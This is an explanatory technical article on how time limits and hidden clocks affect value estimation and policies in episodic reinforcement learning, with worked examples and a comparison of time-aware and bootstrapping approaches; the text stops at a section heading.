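# Time limits and time cues in episodic reinforcement learning

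## Episodes, time limits and what goes wrong when the clock is hidden

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Everything the agent interacts with is called the environment. The interaction runs in discrete steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation (such as a robot's joint angles or the picture on a game screen), picks an action, and receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes, and it learns by changing this policy to get more reward.

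Training usually runs in episodes, each lasting from one reset of the environment to the next. In most set-ups, a time limit ends the episode after a fixed number of steps if nothing else has ended it first. A typical example is Hopper, a standard test in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop forward. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) describes a Hopper episode as ending when the robot falls, its torso tilts backward, or 1,000 steps have passed. The simulator then puts the robot back upright at the starting point.

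The time limit affects how much reward the agent can still earn. A hopper with 900 steps left can earn far more than one with 9 left. This causes problems because the usual observation does not include the time remaining.

### Return, value and the one-step target

An agent tries to maximize its return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return from step *t* is

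$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later than another counts for about 37% as much. The horizon is the period over which rewards count, which may end at a fixed step or be infinite.

A value function estimates the expected return from a given state under a given policy. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, require a state to include everything about the past that affects the future, which is the Markov property. An observation often omits some of this information.

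Agents learn values in one of two ways. Monte Carlo methods wait until the episode is over and add up the rewards that actually came. Bootstrapping methods do not wait. After a single step they take the reward *r* just received, add the discounted estimate for the next state *s′*, and use the sum as the training target:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

Suppose the current estimate for a state is 40, the agent collects a reward of 1, and the estimate for the next state is 45. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 45, or 45.55, so the algorithm raises the estimate of 40 slightly. Over millions of steps, these updates pass information about distant rewards back from state to state. When no further reward can follow, the target is just *r*. So each time an episode stops, the algorithm has to determine which target applies.

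### Two ways for an episode to stop

Whether learning code should bootstrap at the end of an episode depends on why the episode stopped. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the widely used Gymnasium library of training environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination is an ending that is part of the task, such as reaching the goal or falling over, after which no reward can follow. Truncation is a cut-off from outside the task, after which reward could have followed. Time limits are the common case, but a robot leaving its permitted area also counts. The rule in the foundation's current documentation, *Handling Time Limits*, is to bootstrap after a truncation but not after a termination. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks this as the most consequential implementation detail in the field, because code that confuses the two replaces a nonzero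 value with zero.

Whether a time limit is part of the problem or only a convenience for training depends on the kind of task. In fixed-length tasks, the agent is judged on its score after a set number of steps. The limit is part of the task, and running out of time is a termination like any other. Indefinite tasks end at no set time. A maze, for example, ends when the agent finds the exit, however long that takes. Continuing tasks never end. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as examples. In an indefinite or continuing task, a limit of 1,000 steps is only a convenience for training. The same line of code can set either kind of limit, so the code alone doesn't show which kind it is.

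Time limits are useful even on tasks that have none of their own. They stop an agent from walking in circles forever and, more importantly, the resets help it learn. Farrahi and Mahmood tested this on a simulated arm with two joints that had to reach a series of targets. The agent learned when the arm was reset every 50 steps. Without those resets, most of ten runs of a million steps either failed or learned far more slowly, and the arm spent long periods motionless or jammed against the limit of its base joint.

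Wan and colleagues found similar results with four algorithms on five simulated robots. They compared training without resets to training with random resets, which had a 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at each step. The random resets generally produced significantly better policies. Without resets, a humanoid that was supposed to learn to stand up stayed stuck in a poor posture that a reset would have moved it out of. In another task, a swimming robot's front segment kept turning in one direction until its angle reached −50 radians, far outside the useful range, while resets kept the angle near its starting value.

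So dropping the limit fixes the problem but has a significant drawback. Unlike a fixed time limit, these random resets can't be predicted from the number of steps already taken, provided a reset is equally likely at every step.

### Why time predicts value

Take an agent that balances a pole on a cart and earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. Let it be good enough never to drop the pole, and let γ be 0.99. With *n* steps left, its return is

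$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

If a pole-balancing agent earns a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, and keeps the pole up until the time limit, its discounted return is about 100 with 1,000 steps left, 63 with 100 left, 9.6 with 10 left, and 1 on the last step. The pole may stand at exactly the same angle in all four cases.

Without a time limit, the return would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 100. A thousand steps give almost the same return at this discount, so the remaining time makes a noticeable difference only in the last few hundred steps.

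The same pattern holds when rewards are not constant. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) uses the fact that if rewards are never negative and the rules of the environment do not change over time, the best achievable value of a state can only stay level or fall as the remaining time shrinks. Remaining time still predicts value when rewards are negative, but the direction can reverse. An agent that receives a reward of −1 per step and cannot reach the exit has a value of −63 with 100 steps left and −9.6 with 10 left.

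The best action sometimes depends on time as well as the state. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper that uses these methods, divides the best policy for a fixed-length process into two phases. For most of the process, the best action depends only on the state. Near the end, as fewer future rewards remain, it can also depend on the step number, even though the rules and rewards have not changed. A process with an infinite horizon has no second phase.

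### State aliasing

An agent without a clock gets the same observation in situations that have different values. This problem, called state aliasing, is much older than the debate about time limits. In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) described it for robots with limited perception and called it perceptual aliasing. Their example shows why the harm goes beyond imprecise value estimates.

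Seven states, numbered 0 to 6, lead in a row to a goal worth 5,000, and the discount factor is 0.8. The best policy is to move right every time. States 2 and 5 have true values of 2,048 and 4,000, but they look identical to the agent, so it keeps a single estimate for both, somewhere in between. From state 3, moving back to state 2 now seems better than moving forward to state 4, so the agent turns around. It then seldom reaches state 5, so the shared estimate falls toward the value of state 2 and moving forward looks better again. When the agent starts reaching state 5 again, the estimate rises and the agent turns around once more, so the policy never settles.

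When the clock is hidden, an agent cannot distinguish between the same state at different times. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) describes a task with a time limit of *T* steps as a stack of *T* copies of the environment. Every action moves the agent to the next copy, and the episode ends after the last one. A time-blind agent, meaning one without a clock, cannot tell which copy it is in.

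The pole shows what happens to its estimates. Set the limit at 100 steps and let the learning code treat the cut-off as a termination. On 99 steps out of 100, the target for "pole upright" is 1 + 0.99*v*, where *v* is the current estimate for "pole upright" itself. On the last step the target is 1. The observation is the same and the targets conflict, so the estimate settles where they balance:

$$v = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.99 \times v$$

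That gives *v* ≈ 50.3. The true value falls from 63 at the start of the episode to 1 at the end, so 50.3 is too low early on and far too high late. A Monte Carlo learner would average the actual returns instead and get about 37. Both methods do their arithmetic correctly, but no single number can match a value that changes during the episode.

In effect, the time-blind agent treats a scheduled cut-off as a small random risk of ending at every step, here 1%. As Pardo and colleagues point out, that risk depends on what the agent does as well as on the state it is in. If the agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode, it meets the cut-off there once in *T* steps, so the apparent chance of ending there is 1/*T*. If it always leaves the starting state at once, it never meets the cut-off there, and the apparent chance is zero, even though the environment is the same.

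The conflict therefore grows as the agent learns. A beginner drops the pole after 20 steps and never gets near a limit of 100, so its targets for an upright pole are consistent. As it improves, more of its episodes run to the limit, and a perfectly upright pole starts to receive the stray targets of 1. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (Zhang and Sutton, 2017) makes the general point that a timeout makes the environment non-stationary, meaning that its apparent rules drift over the course of training.

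An agent chooses by comparing values, so the comparison would still come out right if every value were off by the same amount. Usually the errors differ, which can lead the agent to choose a worse action.

### The Two-Goal Gridworld

Pardo and colleagues built a small example, a grid with goals in two opposite corners. Reaching the top-right goal gives a reward of 50, and reaching the bottom-left goal gives 20. The agent can move up, down, left or right with a penalty of 1 per move, or stay where it is with no penalty. An episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps, and each new episode starts in a random cell.

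The agent learns by tabular Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. It keeps a table of estimated values, one for each action in each cell. After each step, it nudges the relevant entry toward the one-step target, which uses the highest value in the next cell to estimate the return from there. During training, it acts at random until the table settles.

The time-blind agent uses one table for all three steps and treats every cut-off as a termination. In a cell next to the 50 goal, moving into the goal gives a reward of 50, minus a step penalty of 1, and ends the episode. The target for this move is 49 at every step, so the single value in the table is correct.

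One cell further back the targets split. The move still costs 1. If it was the first or second step of the episode, the target also includes 0.99 times the value of the next cell. If it was the third, time is up and the target is only −1. The agent meets the three cases about equally often, which gives

$$v = \tfrac{2}{3}(-1 + 0.99\,v') + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = -1 + 0.66\,v'$$

where *v′* is the best value among the neighboring cells. Starting from 49, this yields −1 + 0.66 × 49 ≈ 31.3, then −1 + 0.66 × 31.3 ≈ 19.7, then about 12.0. The table sets these estimates beside the true best values, for cells where only the 50 goal is in play.

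| Moves to the 50 goal | Time-blind estimate | True value, 3 steps left | True value, 2 steps left | True value, 1 step left | Value with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 44.6 |

The zeros are cells from which the agent cannot arrive in time, where the best it can do is stay put.

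Two moves away, the estimate is roughly an average over the three possible times, as in the pole example. The error is worse four moves away, where the estimate is 12.0 even though no episode that starts there can reach the goal and every possible true value is zero. That estimate comes from the cell three moves away, whose own estimate is high because an agent that *starts* there has three steps left and can just reach the goal. An agent that arrives there from four moves away has only two steps left, but the table can't distinguish the two cases. On a large enough grid, the recursion would give positive estimates as far as seven moves from the goal.

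Because of the leak, the time-blind agent sets off even from four moves away. It makes three moves, collects a discounted penalty of −2.97, and gets no goal reward, when staying put would have incurred no penalty. Pardo and colleagues report that it always heads for the closest goal, whether or not it has time to get there.

They trained two other agents on the same grid. The time-aware agent has a separate table for each step of the episode. It goes for the closest goal when there is enough time and otherwise stays in place, which is the best policy for a three-step task. The bootstrapping agent has a single table and no clock, but when time runs out it still adds the estimated value of the cell it has reached, as though the episode would continue. Its values are in the last column. It heads for the 50 goal from everywhere, even from cells right beside the 20 goal, because taking the 20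 is worth 19 and, with no time limit, the 50 goal is worth more than that from as far as 23 moves away. This policy would be terrible under a three-step limit but is right for an agent that will have all the time it needs.

The time-blind agent's policy solves neither the three-step task nor the task without a limit, and its values are a mixture of the two. It sets out on walks that it can't finish in three steps, and it takes the 20 in cells where an agent without a limit should skip it.

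The time-blind agent does not need a clock to act optimally in this gridworld. Every episode starts with three steps left, so the rule "walk to a goal if one is within three moves, otherwise stay" is optimal, and it depends only on position. The agent could have represented this policy, but aliasing prevented the agent from learning it.

Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, separates these two kinds of failure exactly, in a problem where the hidden variable is not time. The agent observes and steers one quantity while a second, hidden quantity keeps disturbing it. The best policy available without the hidden quantity is only 10.4% worse than an ideal controller. But the average update of a standard bootstrapping learner comes to rest at a policy 35% worse than the best available one, because the hidden disturbances distort its value estimates.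 Gözel does not prove that actual runs reach this resting point, though when she started six runs at the best available policy, all six moved away from it. Giving the learner a memory of past observations did not help, but making it look further ahead before relying on its own estimates did.

The gridworld fits that pattern. Monte Carlo methods use the actual return through the end of the episode and never bootstrap, and Pardo and colleagues note that they do not suffer from the leak. From four moves away the actual return is never positive, so no positive value can build up. Looking further ahead fixes only the learning problem, however. If the best action changes as time runs out, a policy that cannot observe the remaining time cannot be optimal, no matter how the agent learns it.

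### When a hidden clock does little harm

Time-blind agents have been the default for years, and many perform well despite these problems. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, most of which can be checked with the numbers already given.

The limit can be set so long that agents rarely reach it. Zhang and Sutton chose limits of 5,000 steps for a gridworld, 1,000 for a simulated moon landing and 10,000 for the video game Pong so that episodes would rarely time out. They also bootstrapped past the timeouts that remained. Long limits work for tasks that end on their own. In a continuing task, every episode runs to the limit, so a longer limit reduces the error but doesn't remove it. For the perfectly balanced pole, the time-blind estimate is 50 with a limit of 100 steps, 91 with a limit of 1,000 and 99 with a limit of 10,000, while the value with no limit is 100.

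Strong discounting also reduces the problem, because distant rewards then add little to the value, and a cut-off that removes them changes it little. At γ = 0.99, the value of a balanced pole stays within 10% of its full size until about 230 steps before the end, and at γ = 0.9 until 22 steps before. But strong discounting also makes the agent short-sighted, which in many tasks is worse than the original problem.

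In some tasks, the agent seldom meets the same state at different times. If every episode starts in the same place and the agent moves steadily forward, it passes each point at roughly the same step, so hiding the clock causes little confusion. A balanced pole, by contrast, looks the same throughout the episode.

Finally, the observation may contain other clues to the time. In a running task, the distance covered so far is a fair substitute for a clock. An agent with a memory, such as a recurrent network or a stack of recent observations, may also be able to infer roughly how long the episode has lasted. Pardo and colleagues expect this to help "to an extent", but Gözel's result is a reason not to rely on it. Such clues can also be a drawback, because a policy that can infer the time can come to depend on it.

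Many tasks meet none of these conditions, and researchers have taken three views on how to handle them. The first is that the agent should observe the remaining time (time-awareness), because under a real limit the time left is part of the state. The second is that a training limit is only an interruption, so the agent should keep estimating value past it (partial-episode bootstrapping) and needs no clock. The third is that the policy should not depend on time, because time is a shortcut, a cue that predicts success in training but stops doing so when conditions change.

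## The view that the agent should be told how much time is left

If a task really ends at step *T*, the number of steps left is part of its state, because it limits the reward that can still follow. A soccer team that is a goal down with two minutes left should attack, even if that leaves its own goal open. With eighty minutes left, it usually shouldn't take that risk, although the ball and the players may be in the same places. So an agent that faces a real deadline should observe the time remaining.

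Pardo and colleagues build their argument for time-awareness from the return. With a real limit, the sum of future rewards stops at step *T*:

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T$$

This sum has finitely many terms, so it stays finite even when γ is 1 and a late reward counts as much as an early one. The number of terms depends on *t*, so the value function needs a second argument, the remaining time:

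$$v_\pi(s,\,T-t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_{t:T} \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

The one-step target changes accordingly. After the agent receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode has ended, for any reason} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The learning code still treats the time limit as a termination, as it does for a time-blind agent, but the target of *r* on the last step now applies only to the estimate for one step left. For the balanced pole, that estimate settles at 1, the estimate for two steps left at 1.99, for three at 2.97, and so on up to 63 for a hundred. The targets no longer conflict because each applies to a different estimate.

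### Working backward from the last step

When the rules of the environment are known, an old method called backward induction finds the best policy exactly. VP and Bhatnagar (2021), in *Finite Horizon Q-learning*, write it out for action values, the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterward. They count costs from the first step onward. In terms of rewards, with *n* for the number of steps left, the method is

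$$Q_0(s,a) = 0, \qquad Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{n-1}(s',a')\,\right]$$

The calculation starts with one step left, when the best action is the one that has the largest immediate reward. With two steps left, the value of each action is its immediate reward plus the best one-step value of the state it leads to, which is known from the first round. Each later round uses the results of the one before it, and after *T* rounds the table gives the best action in each state for every possible remaining time. The agent takes the best action for *T* steps left, then the best for *T* − 1, and so on down to one.

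VP and Bhatnagar prove that the resulting policy is optimal. It is a list of *T* rules, one per step, and the rules usually differ. VP and Bhatnagar note that a single fixed rule is always good enough in the standard infinite-horizon problem but rarely when the horizon is finite. The Two-Goal Gridworld was one of the finite-horizon problems where a single rule was enough.

An agent that doesn't know the rules can learn the same table from experience. After each move, it adjusts the entry for *n* steps left toward the sum of the reward and the best entry for the next state with *n* − 1 steps left. VP and Bhatnagar prove that these estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1.

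Part of the reason is that no estimate depends on itself. The time-blind estimate for the pole appeared on both sides of its own equation, so an error in it could compound. In the time-indexed version, the target for the last step contains no estimate, so that step's value settles first. The step before it then has a fixed target, and so on back to the start. *Asymptotics of Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks* (2019) uses this recursion to prove that a Q-learning network converges in the limit of a very wide layer, for every discount factor up to and including 1. The corresponding proof for an infinite horizon does not cover all discount factors.

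A program can represent the time in several ways. *Simulation-Based Neural Policies for Portfolio Choice* (2026) describes the most literal, a separate small network for each decision date. Training runs backwards from the last decision date, and each network learns from the outcome of the rest of the period, with the later networks frozen and making the remaining decisions. Each network has only 1,186 parameters, so this takes little compute when there are few dates, but a robot that acts a thousand times per episode would need a thousand networks. The 2019 convergence proof uses a compromise in which all time steps share a hidden layer and each has its own output weights. The simplest option is to add the time to the observation as another number and train a single network. What the agent learns about one time then carries over to nearby times, but the network may smooth over a sharp change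 in the last few steps.

### From optimal control to deep reinforcement learning

People who worked on optimal control already knew all this, since backward induction is a basic tool in that field. It took longer to become common in reinforcement learning, which developed around the infinite-horizon problem. Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, observed that an agent could solve the finite-horizon problem with the usual algorithms if its state included the time. He also thought this was wasteful, because it ignores what is already known about the environment's structure.

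In a thousand-step task, adding the time to the state multiplies the number of states by a thousand, and an ordinary algorithm treats "pole upright, 400 steps left" and "pole upright, 399 steps left" as unrelated. Yet if the physics doesn't change over time, one observed movement of the pole is valid for every remaining time and could update all thousand entries at once. Harada's algorithm considers many time steps together in this way. *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon* (Garçia and Ndiaye, 1998) compared other algorithms for the same kind of problem.

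Pardo and colleagues credit Harada with first showing in reinforcement learning why time matters in time-limited problems, and say that the field had since mostly overlooked the point, including in the design of its popular benchmarks. They give up his shortcut to make their version more general. They let the rewards and the rules change during the episode, so a transition observed at step 10 may not hold at step 500.

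The more general version also covers tasks that change during an episode. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2021), in *Bellman's Principle of Optimality in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Time-Varying Tasks*, included the time of each visit in the state so that an agent could handle a changing objective. Including the time is routine in finance, where contracts have expiry dates. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) adds the current stage to the state, giving only the finite horizon as the reason.

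Harada's worry about efficiency remains. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for Q-learning with a separate estimate for each of *H* steps. The guarantee requires *H* times as many samples as the best possible, which is achieved by a method that first builds a model of the environment. Q-learning has a similar gap in the infinite-horizon case, so tracking the time step is not the only cause.

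### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues designed a tiny task in which the best action depends on how much time is left. The agent starts in state A. On each step it can stay there, for a reward of 0, or jump to state B, for a reward of 1. It can't leave state B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after *T* steps.

Backward induction solves this in a few lines, with no discounting. With one step left, jumping pays 1 and staying pays 0, so the agent should jump. With two steps left, jumping pays 1 and then costs 1 in the trap, for a total of 0. Staying pays nothing now but leaves the agent in A with one step to go, which is worth 1, so it should stay. In general, jumping with *k* steps left brings 1 and then *k* − 1 penalties:

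$$1 - (k-1) = 2 - k$$

Waiting is worth 1 whenever *k* is at least 2, so the best policy is to stay for *T* − 1 steps and then jump. This policy earns 1 however long the episode is.

A time-blind agent sees "A" on every step until it jumps. If its rule for A is "jump", it jumps on the first step and collects 2 − *T*, which is −98 in a hundred-step episode. If its rule is "stay", it collects 0. Pardo and colleagues conclude that staying is the best the agent can do in any episode longer than one step.

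Random choice hardly helps. Suppose the agent jumps with a fixed probability *p* on each step it spends in A. It gains 1 if it jumps with one step left, gains nothing with two left, loses 1 with three left, and loses more if it jumps earlier. It can reach the last step in A only if it hasn't already jumped, so when *T* is 3 or more, it is at least as likely to jump with three steps left as with one. The best *p* is therefore 0. The one exception to Pardo and colleagues' conclusion is *T* = 2, where the agent can't jump early enough to lose anything. A time-blind agent that jumps with probability 0.5 has an expected return of 0.25 there, still well below 1.

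Unlike in the Two-Goal Gridworld, the time-blind agent cannot follow the best policy on this task, so even Monte Carlo learning fails.

### The Queue of Cars

The Last Moment problem is artificial, since arguably few real tasks contain a trap that becomes harmless when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues' second task is closer to an ordinary decision about risk. A car is stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. On each step the driver can stay in the queue, which moves the car forward one slot with a 50% chance, or try to overtake, which moves it forward with an 80% chance but carries a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. In the 2017 workshop version, the limit is 15 steps. A driver who never overtakes advances 7.5 slots on average in that time, and so will usually be late.

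A short calculation, made here for illustration and not taken from the paper, shows how the best action depends on the clock. It uses no discounting and assumes that in the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts the car stays where it is. Take a car one slot from the exit. With one step left, staying in the queue succeeds with probability 0.5 and overtaking with probability 0.8, so the driver should overtake. With two steps left, a failed first attempt leaves one more try, and the best thing to do with that try is to overtake:

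$$\text{stay: } 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.90 \qquad \text{overtake: } 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$$

Now the safe move is better. Overtaking is still more likely to work on the first attempt, but it can end in a crash, after which the car can't try again. The table continues the calculation and adds the case of a car two slots from the exit. Each entry is the chance of reaching the exit if the driver takes that action now and acts optimally afterward.

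| Steps left | One slot away: stay | One slot away: overtake | Two slots away: stay | Two slots away: overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | **0.80** | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | **0.90** | 0.88 | 0.40 | **0.64** |
| 3 | **0.95** | 0.89 | 0.77 | **0.78** |
| 4 | **0.98** | 0.90 | **0.87** | 0.84 |

The best choice depends on the time left relative to the distance left. One slot away, the driver should overtake only on the last step, but two slots away, overtaking is still the better choice with three steps left. A driver who can see only the distance has to use a fixed probability of overtaking in each slot. With one slot and three steps to go, the best fixed probability is about one half, which gives a 0.90 chance of success, compared with 0.95 for a driver with a clock. The difference is modest, and it seems to give a fairer picture than the Last Moment problem of how much a clock helps when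 the stakes are moderate.

In Pardo and colleagues' experiment, the agent that observed the remaining time learned to base its overtaking on both the time and its position. The time-blind agents learned a fixed mixture of the two actions for each position. The mixtures varied with the random start, and none was optimal.

### Time elapsed and time remaining

If every episode has the same time limit, the agent can also use a count of the steps so far, because the elapsed time determines the remaining time. With a limit of 50 steps, for example, 10 steps always remain after step 40. Pardo and colleagues point out that the agent could do this counting itself, with no extra signal from the environment.

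Elapsed time is not enough when the limit varies. Suppose episodes of the Last Moment problem last either 5 or 10 steps, with equal probability, and the agent can see only how many steps have passed. If it jumps on step 5, it earns 1 in the short episodes and −4 in the long ones, an average of −1.5. Its best plan is to wait until step 10, which earns 1 in the long episodes and 0 in the short ones, an average of 0.5. An agent that observes the remaining time earns 1 in every episode. Pardo and colleagues chose remaining time for this reason, even though all their tasks had fixed limits.

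The clock's scaling also matters. Their agents received the remaining time as a number between −1 and 1, which is harmless when every episode has the same length. If episode lengths varied and the code scaled each clock by that episode's limit, the halfway mark could mean 25 steps left in one episode and 500 in another, which would bring back state aliasing.

Even with a fixed time limit, an agent can't work out how much time is left by counting steps when the steps take different amounts of time. Harada suggested actions of random duration as an extension of his model. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) gives a routing example. A driver crosses a grid of 25 intersections toward one corner, each road takes a random time, and the goal is to maximize the chance of arriving before the time budget runs out. Two drivers who have each passed four intersections can have very different amounts of time left. Training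 episodes also start with different budgets, so the agent's table of values has an entry for each combination of intersection, next turn and remaining budget.

The learned route depends on the time budget. At the intersection in the middle of the grid, the best turn is down when fewer than about 17 units of time remain and right when there are more. Farhi interprets the route down as shorter but riskier and the route right as longer but more reliable, the same tradeoff as in the Queue of Cars.

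### The comparison on 19 control tasks

These small problems prove that a clock can matter. Pardo and colleagues tested whether it matters on tasks that researchers actually use, choosing 19 simulated control tasks from OpenAI's Gym collection, including a two-legged walker, a humanoid and Hopper. The limit was 1,000 steps in every task except Reacher, in which an arm has 50 steps to reach for a target.

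Pardo and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a policy network together with a value network, whose estimates are used to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. One version received the usual observations, and the other also received the remaining time. Both treated the time limit as a termination. They trained each version with 10 random seeds per task, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with a factor of 1.

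With a discount factor of 0.99, the time-aware and time-blind agents often improved at the same rate early in training. Later, the time-blind agent leveled off while the time-aware agent kept improving, for instance on the walker and the humanoid. Aliasing would explain this pattern, since the targets conflict more often as more episodes reach the time limit.

At a discount factor of 1 the gap was larger, and the time-blind agent's performance often collapsed during training. In the inverted pendulum, a balancing task like the pole, the true value of a balanced pendulum at a discount of 0.99 barely changes until the last few hundred steps, so a constant estimate is about right for most of the episode. At a discount of 1, the value falls by one on every step, from 1,000 to 1, so no constant estimate stays accurate for long. The agent with a clock learned the correct decline in value, exponential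 at 0.99 and linear at 1, while the time-blind agent learned a flat line in both cases.

*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides some independent support. It added the remaining time to the observations for PPO and a second algorithm, on a different set of simulated robots, and reported a large effect on performance.

The clock improved results on many of the 19 tasks, but not all. More importantly, both the policy and the value network received the clock, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more accurate value estimates from the benefit of actions that change with time. The late plateaus and the pendulum curves suggest that much of the gain came from the value estimates. Once the pendulum is balanced, the time left has little effect on the best action, since the pole has to stay up until the end either way. If better estimates do explain much of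 the gain, part of the evidence for time-awareness is evidence that aliasing hurts learning, and a method that removed the aliasing without giving the policy a clock might do about as well.

### The Hopper's dive

In one case, the clock clearly did change the agent's actions. Pardo and colleagues also trained the one-legged hopper with a limit of 300 time steps. The hopper earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for every time step it stays up, and the episode ends if its body drops below 0.7 meters. The agent with a clock hopped normally for most of the episode, then threw itself forward just before the limit.

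A hopper that falls loses all the reward it would have earned afterward. That is nearly all of the episode's reward early on but almost none a few steps from the end, so the dive makes sense then if it gains some distance. The time-blind agent never learned to dive. With a discount factor of 1, it instead learned to stay where it was and collect the bonus for not falling.

Whether the dive is correct depends on the task. If the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, the agent should dive, because a policy that keeps hopping to the end covers less distance. If the 300 steps were only a convenience for training and the robot is supposed to keep going, the dive is a mistake, because it leaves the robot on the ground at step 300. Pardo and colleagues present the dive as a success of time-awareness, but they also say that such a policy is not viable for a robot that has to move forward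 indefinitely.

In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot in simulation to reach a target within six seconds, and gave the remaining time to both its policy and its value network. Because the ending was now a known part of the task, they stopped bootstrapping past it, and training became more stable. The robot earned its main reward only for being near the target during the final second. When that window was too short, the policy learned to jump or lean toward the target at the last moment. In simulation, the reset came before any consequences, but a real robot would have crashed. The researchers kept the time input and made the window long enough that the robot had to stop at the target and stand there.

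The deadline and discounting together caused a second problem. The policy learned to stand still for most of the six seconds and then sprint, because walking incurs small penalties for effort and a discounted penalty counts for less the later it comes. Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for standing still far from the target.

After training, they also ran the policy without a deadline by keeping the target three meters ahead of the robot and feeding the policy a constant in place of the real countdown. The robot walked continuously for over 100 meters in simulation, though it had trained only on six-second episodes. A smaller constant made it walk faster. With a constant input, the policy always takes the action that is best with, say, three seconds left, and it never reaches the final moments in which its behavior would change. So a time-aware policy can still be useful without a deadline,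 provided that somebody can choose a sensible number for it to observe.

Freezing the clock removes the countdown but not the habits the policy learned from its reward. *Prepare to Turn* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a policy trained to reach one target and stay there has to run through a series of them. Such policies typically observe the remaining time and are rewarded for standing at the target near the end of the episode. The robot moves in a stop-and-go fashion, slowing down at every target as though it were the last. The paper attributes this to the reward and to the robot's inability to see where it has to go next. Its own method shows the robot the next target as well as the current one, and keeps rewarding it for each target it has reached while it moves on to the others.

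## The view that a training time limit is an interruption, not an ending

Many time limits are not part of the task. A researcher who wants a robot to walk indefinitely may still reset it every 1,000 steps to help it learn. At step 1,000 the robot may be upright and walking well, and it would have kept earning reward without the reset. It is therefore wrong for the learning code to record the future reward as zero. The code should record an estimate of what the robot would have earned.

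*Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on the library of the same name, illustrates the difference between termination and truncation with a race of a fixed number of laps. The agent should plan for exactly that many laps if the last one ends in termination, but should drive as though the race will continue if it ends in truncation.

Pardo and colleagues call their version of this idea partial-episode bootstrapping. It changes only the training target at the cut-off, and the agent receives no time input.

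### Counting the reward after the cut-off

The derivation starts from the return with no time limit and splits it at step *T*, where the reset happens:

$$G_t = \underbrace{R_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T}_{G_{t:T}} + \gamma^{T-t}\left(R_{T+1} + \gamma R_{T+2} + \dots\right)$$

The agent observes the first part. It never observes the part in brackets, because the reset comes first, but that part is just the return from the last state, *S<sub>T</sub>*, and its expected value is the value of *S<sub>T</sub>*. So

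$$v_\pi(s) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_{t:T}\right]}_{\text{before the limit}} + \underbrace{\gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[v_\pi(S_T)\right]}_{\text{after the limit}}$$

where both averages are over episodes that are in state *s* at step *t*.

In the balanced-pole example, the reward is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Ten steps before the limit, the observed rewards are worth 9.6. The last state is worth 100, which discounting over ten steps reduces to 90.4, so the total is 100. A hundred steps before the limit, the two parts are 63.4 and 36.6, which also add up to 100.

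The corrected one-step target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

For the pole, every target is now 1 + 0.99*v*, including the one on the last step, and the estimate settles at 100. The conflict between targets disappears without a clock, because the value with no time limit is the same at every step. (This assumes that the rewards and the rules of the environment don't themselves change over time.)

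Another way to count the missing reward is to keep the simulation running. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends each episode past its nominal limit until the reward still missing is too small to matter. If no reward is larger than *r*<sub>max</sub>, then *k* extra steps leave at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

uncounted. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, getting this below 1 takes 459 extra steps per episode. With a discount factor of 0.999, it takes about 6,900. This method doesn't depend on an accurate value estimate at the cut-off, but the extra steps can easily cost more than the episode itself.

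### Saving the last observation

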